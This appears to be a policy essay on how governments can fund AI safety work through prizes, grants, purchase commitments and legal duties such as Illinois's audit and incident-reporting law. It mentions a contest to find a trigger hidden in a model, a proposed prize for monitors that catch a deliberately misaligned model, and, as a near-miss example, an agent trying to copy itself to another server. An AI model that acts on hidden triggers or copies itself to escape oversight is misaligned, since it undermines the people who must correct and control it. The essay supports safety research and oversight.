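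The conjecture has to be worth proving. A theorem might show that a system never deceives anyone if we assume the system can perfectly predict its own behaviour. The proof could be correct and still not apply to real models. A proof checker can't detect this problem, so experts would have to choose the conjectures, and most of the public money should go to the people who develop those conjectures.

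A funder can also guide research without ordering a particular result. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025) listed 21 areas of technical safety research, marked the ones the funder favoured, and said that proposals in some areas would face a high bar. Applicants could still choose their own methods.

Interpretability is easier to test. Delaney mentions a $50,000 competition in which the trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel hid a trigger in an openly available model for people to find. The organisers knew the answer, so checking entries was easy. But a tool that finds a planted trigger might miss a tendency to deceive that nobody planted. A government laboratory could make the contest more useful by hiding several kinds of behaviour, including some that contestants had not practised on.

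The prize should leave the method open because, Delaney warns, the field may change direction within a year. Longer research still needs grants. Schmidt Sciences, a charitable funder, offered $300,000 to $1 million for projects on detecting and reducing deception in AI models, according to *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)*. A government entering this area should check what such funders have already paid for.

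### What a promise to buy would need

Delaney thinks pull funding is most promising for hardware that verifies how people use AI chips. If two countries agreed to stop training more powerful models but keep running existing ones, each would want evidence that the other's data centres were only running models. The AI Futures Project, a research group, has argued for fitting data centres with devices that make training impossible. Delaney suggests an advance market commitment for a set number of these devices, or a prize for a working prototype.

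Either would need a detailed product standard. The pass marks below are invented, but a real standard would have to cover the same points.

| Part of the standard | Example of a pass mark | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | Existing models run at least 95 per cent as fast | Run the same tasks with and without the device |
| Blocked use | Nobody can train a model above a set size | Pay attackers to try for three months |
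| Tampering | Opening the device leaves marks an inspector can see | Mix opened devices with untouched ones and ask inspectors to sort them |
| Secrecy | The device reveals no model weights or customer data | Independent review of the design, followed by attacks |
| Supply | 10,000 devices at £2,500 each | Inspect the factory and count deliveries |

The tampering requirement could call for chips that show evidence of tampering or chips that prevent it. CNAS (2024), an American think tank, draws this distinction and considers the first kind relatively feasible and possibly good enough where inspectors can visit. Where they can't, the standard would have to require the second kind, which is harder to build.

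Engineers still have to develop basic parts. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a secure enclosure around the chip and a dedicated processor that checks what the chip is doing. It proposes four research projects, including a trustworthy version of that processor and an accurate record of the chip's calculations. A government that fixed its standard today might commit itself to a design that turns out to be easy to defeat.

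Grants or a managed programme should therefore come first. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* recommends either a programme like DARPA's or a time-limited non-profit with public backing. Its authors, Ammann and Dalrymple, have both directed ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme. In *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*, Longview Philanthropy offered $2 million to $10 million for designs, prototypes and attempts to break them.

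Suppose the device costs £15 million to develop and £500 to make. If a government promised to buy 10,000 at £2,500 each, the company would make a £5 million profit. Such promises usually guard against useless products by making customers pay part of the price. That wouldn't work here, because few data-centre owners would pay even £50 for a device that limits what they can do with their own chips. The government would have to buy the devices outright, or a law or treaty would have to require them.

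Software that monitors AI agents could suit a prize sooner. Delaney suggests asking teams to use a weak model to build a supervisor that can catch harmful actions by a stronger, deliberately misaligned model. To win, a supervisor would have to reach a minimum detection rate within a fixed computing budget. The standard would also need to limit false alarms and include some secret attacks that teams couldn't train for.

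Delaney also argues that prizes suit donors whose investments are growing quickly, because they can keep the money invested until somebody wins. One reader replied that this helps only if the donor expects higher returns than the teams do. For a government, the delay probably makes prizes more expensive. If a start-up needs a 15 per cent annual return, £10 million paid in three years is worth £6.6 million to it today. A government that borrows at 4 per cent would have to set aside £8.9 million today for the same payment. Smaller prizes along the way would narrow that gap.

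### Making companies pay instead

A government can also require companies by law to do safety work at their own expense. In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers. The requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028 and applies to companies that train the largest models and have annual revenue of more than $500 million.

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the auditor must have technical expertise in AI safety and that the company must publish a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The company must give the auditor all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other (Crowell & Moring, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations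 on Frontier AI Systems*). The commitments under the White House accord include none of these terms.

Law firms disagree about what the audit covers. Levi and colleagues say it covers the whole law, while Wilson Sonsini and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* both limit it to the rules on safety frameworks. Each company writes its own framework. If a company promises to test a model's biological abilities once a year, the auditor can check that it did, but may have no grounds to object that a careful company would test every month.

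The fines are also low for companies of this size, at up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. If a thorough audit cost $5 million, paying the first fine would be cheaper, although the company would have to explain itself to the state's attorney general and the public.

A duty works best when one company controls both the system and the information about it. Governments can therefore use duties to obtain evaluations, checks of a developer's claims and incident reports. Duties could also help produce standards and interpretability tools, because auditors will need agreed methods and may pay for software that makes their work easier.

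A law can't order somebody to discover a theory of deception. If it required companies to spend 5 per cent of their research budgets on alignment, they could relabel existing work as alignment. It can't make a volunteer repair a software library either, and no AI company has a natural responsibility for testing a city's wastewater. For these goods, a law can at most collect the money. Illinois already lets its emergency management agency charge large developers for the cost of administering the law. A broader levy of £5 million a year on each of five developers would raise £25 million a year, almost as much as the whole first round of the Alignment Project.

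Incident reporting is the kind of safety work best suited to a legal duty. The government can easily specify what a report must contain, but it can't see the incidents that a company never reports. Paying for each report would attract reports of trivial incidents and leave the serious ones hidden.

Illinois requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Whether they comply depends partly on this comparison:

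Expected fine for silence = chance of discovery × size of the fine

If a company that stays silent has a 20 per cent chance of being caught and fined $1 million, silence costs it $200,000 on average. If it expects an honest report to bring $2 million in lawsuits and lost business, it saves money by keeping quiet. Even with a $3 million fine, the chance of being caught would have to be about 67 per cent to make reporting less expensive than silence. The law's protection for whistleblowers makes discovery more likely, and random inspections of company records would too. A government could also make reporting less expensive by barring the use of prompt reports as evidence in lawsuits, though victims would then lose a source of proof.

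A rule limited to critical incidents will leave out many near misses, such as an agent that tries to copy itself to another server and fails. Britain is considering how companies could identify and report near misses, according to the Cabinet Office, but hasn't settled the details. Deciding what counts as a near miss takes judgement, so a voluntary channel with legal protection may work better than a fine.

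Public money should pay for an office that reads incident reports from companies. IFP suggests a non-profit that would collect warning signs of biological attacks from AI companies, equipment sellers and firms that make DNA to order. A suspicious chat and an odd DNA order may each be too weak as evidence to report to the police, but together they could justify an investigation, and no single company would see both. The office could also publish anonymous lessons from other AI incidents, so that small developers benefit too.

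### Could public money speed up dangerous AI?

One objection to public buying is that safety research overlaps with capability research. For example, IFP's own list of ideas includes tests and training environments that would make AI better at formally verifying complex systems. This could make software much safer, but the same training might also make models better at mathematics and programming in general.

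The objection matters much less for wastewater tests, incident reports and repairs to old software, which do little to help anyone train a stronger model. Alignment theory and interpretability are more likely to help with that.

The harm a grant does, like its benefit, depends on whether the work would have happened without it. If companies would have found a technique within months, a public grant for it adds little danger and little safety. The worrying projects are those that would speed up AI and wouldn't have happened without the grant. A funder could ask applicants how a company might use their results to build a stronger model, and have someone else check the answers. It could then turn down the riskiest proposals or give the results to government testers before anyone else. But keeping results secret for long would defeat the purpose of paying for a public good.

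IFP argues that safety researchers have paid too little attention to defences that still work once dangerous abilities are widespread. This is a good reason to repair software and watch for new viruses however AI progresses, but a weaker reason to fund research that mainly makes those abilities arrive sooner.

Defensive work can also help attackers directly if they steal a list of unrepaired flaws. The Great Refactor is less exposed to this risk because moving a library to Rust can remove many flaws without anyone listing them first.

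### Can officials judge the bids?

Another objection is that governments don't have enough experts to choose good projects. This problem is real and may get worse. IFP expects AI agents to produce a glut of mediocre grant applications, and mentions limiting how many each team can submit.

Governments can get some of the expertise from outside. AISI used outside reviewers to choose its alignment projects, and "The Great Refactor" proposes a technical advisory board with members from security agencies and industry. Reviewers from industry know the subject but may favour their own employers' approach, so the government still needs staff who can tell when they do.

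Such staff don't have to improve decisions much to be worth their salaries:

Required improvement = cost of expert staff / money they oversee

Ten specialists at £200,000 each, including overheads, would cost £2 million a year. If they oversaw £50 million of projects, they would pay for themselves by making those projects 4 per cent more valuable. Avoiding one useless £2 million project a year would be enough. In a £5 million programme, the same team would have to make the projects 40 per cent more valuable, so small programmes should share staff or work through an existing agency.

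The choice of arrangement also affects how much expertise a government needs, and when. A prize requires experts to design the test, but not to predict which team will win. A grant requires people who can recognise a promising idea before there are results. A legal duty leaves much of the judgement to the auditor, but somebody in government still has to recognise a poor audit. An agency without enough experts would therefore do better to start with software repairs or wastewater tests than with alignment theory.

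### Using the arrangements in sequence

Many goods need different arrangements as they develop. For example, DARPA's contest produced repair tools, and an OpenSSF working group is now helping to spread them.

| | Start with | Then | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing open-source software | A prize to build tools | A forum to spread them | Payments for accepted and installed fixes |
| Verification devices | Grants for prototypes | A forum to agree on a standard | A promise to buy, backed by a law or treaty |
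| Incident reporting | A forum to agree on a format | A legal duty to report | A public office that publishes lessons |
| Alignment theory | Grants to develop ideas | Prizes for exact conjectures | Tests on unreleased models by government staff |

Work to protect AI models from theft has begun with a forum on Security Level 5, a proposed level of protection against the most capable governments. The Institute for Security and Technology reports in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that it has brought together more than 50 participants from AI companies, chip suppliers, data centres and national security, and that the group has written an initial standard.

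A forum can write a security standard fairly cheaply because the companies have to contribute what they know about their own systems, but it can't pay for the data centres. IFP estimates that full-scale data centres at this level of security would cost tens of billions of dollars, and proposes starting with a feasibility study and small pilot sites. If attackers hired by the government to test a pilot site got in, the forum could correct its standard before anyone paid for the full-scale data centres.

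Each stage should have a condition for moving to the next. A government should promise to buy 10,000 verification devices only after a prototype has survived a serious attack, and make an incident-reporting format compulsory only after several companies have used it and found that others can understand their reports. A forum might never meet such a condition on its own, so the government should also set a date after which it will write the standard or format itself.

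Governments can also set the order by working backwards from a legal deadline. The Illinois audits begin in January 2028, about 13 months from now, and auditors will need ways to check a company's claims without exposing its models. A research grant awarded in late 2027 would come too late for the first audits. Governments that want those audits to be good should fund work on these methods in early 2027 and try them on volunteer companies that autumn.
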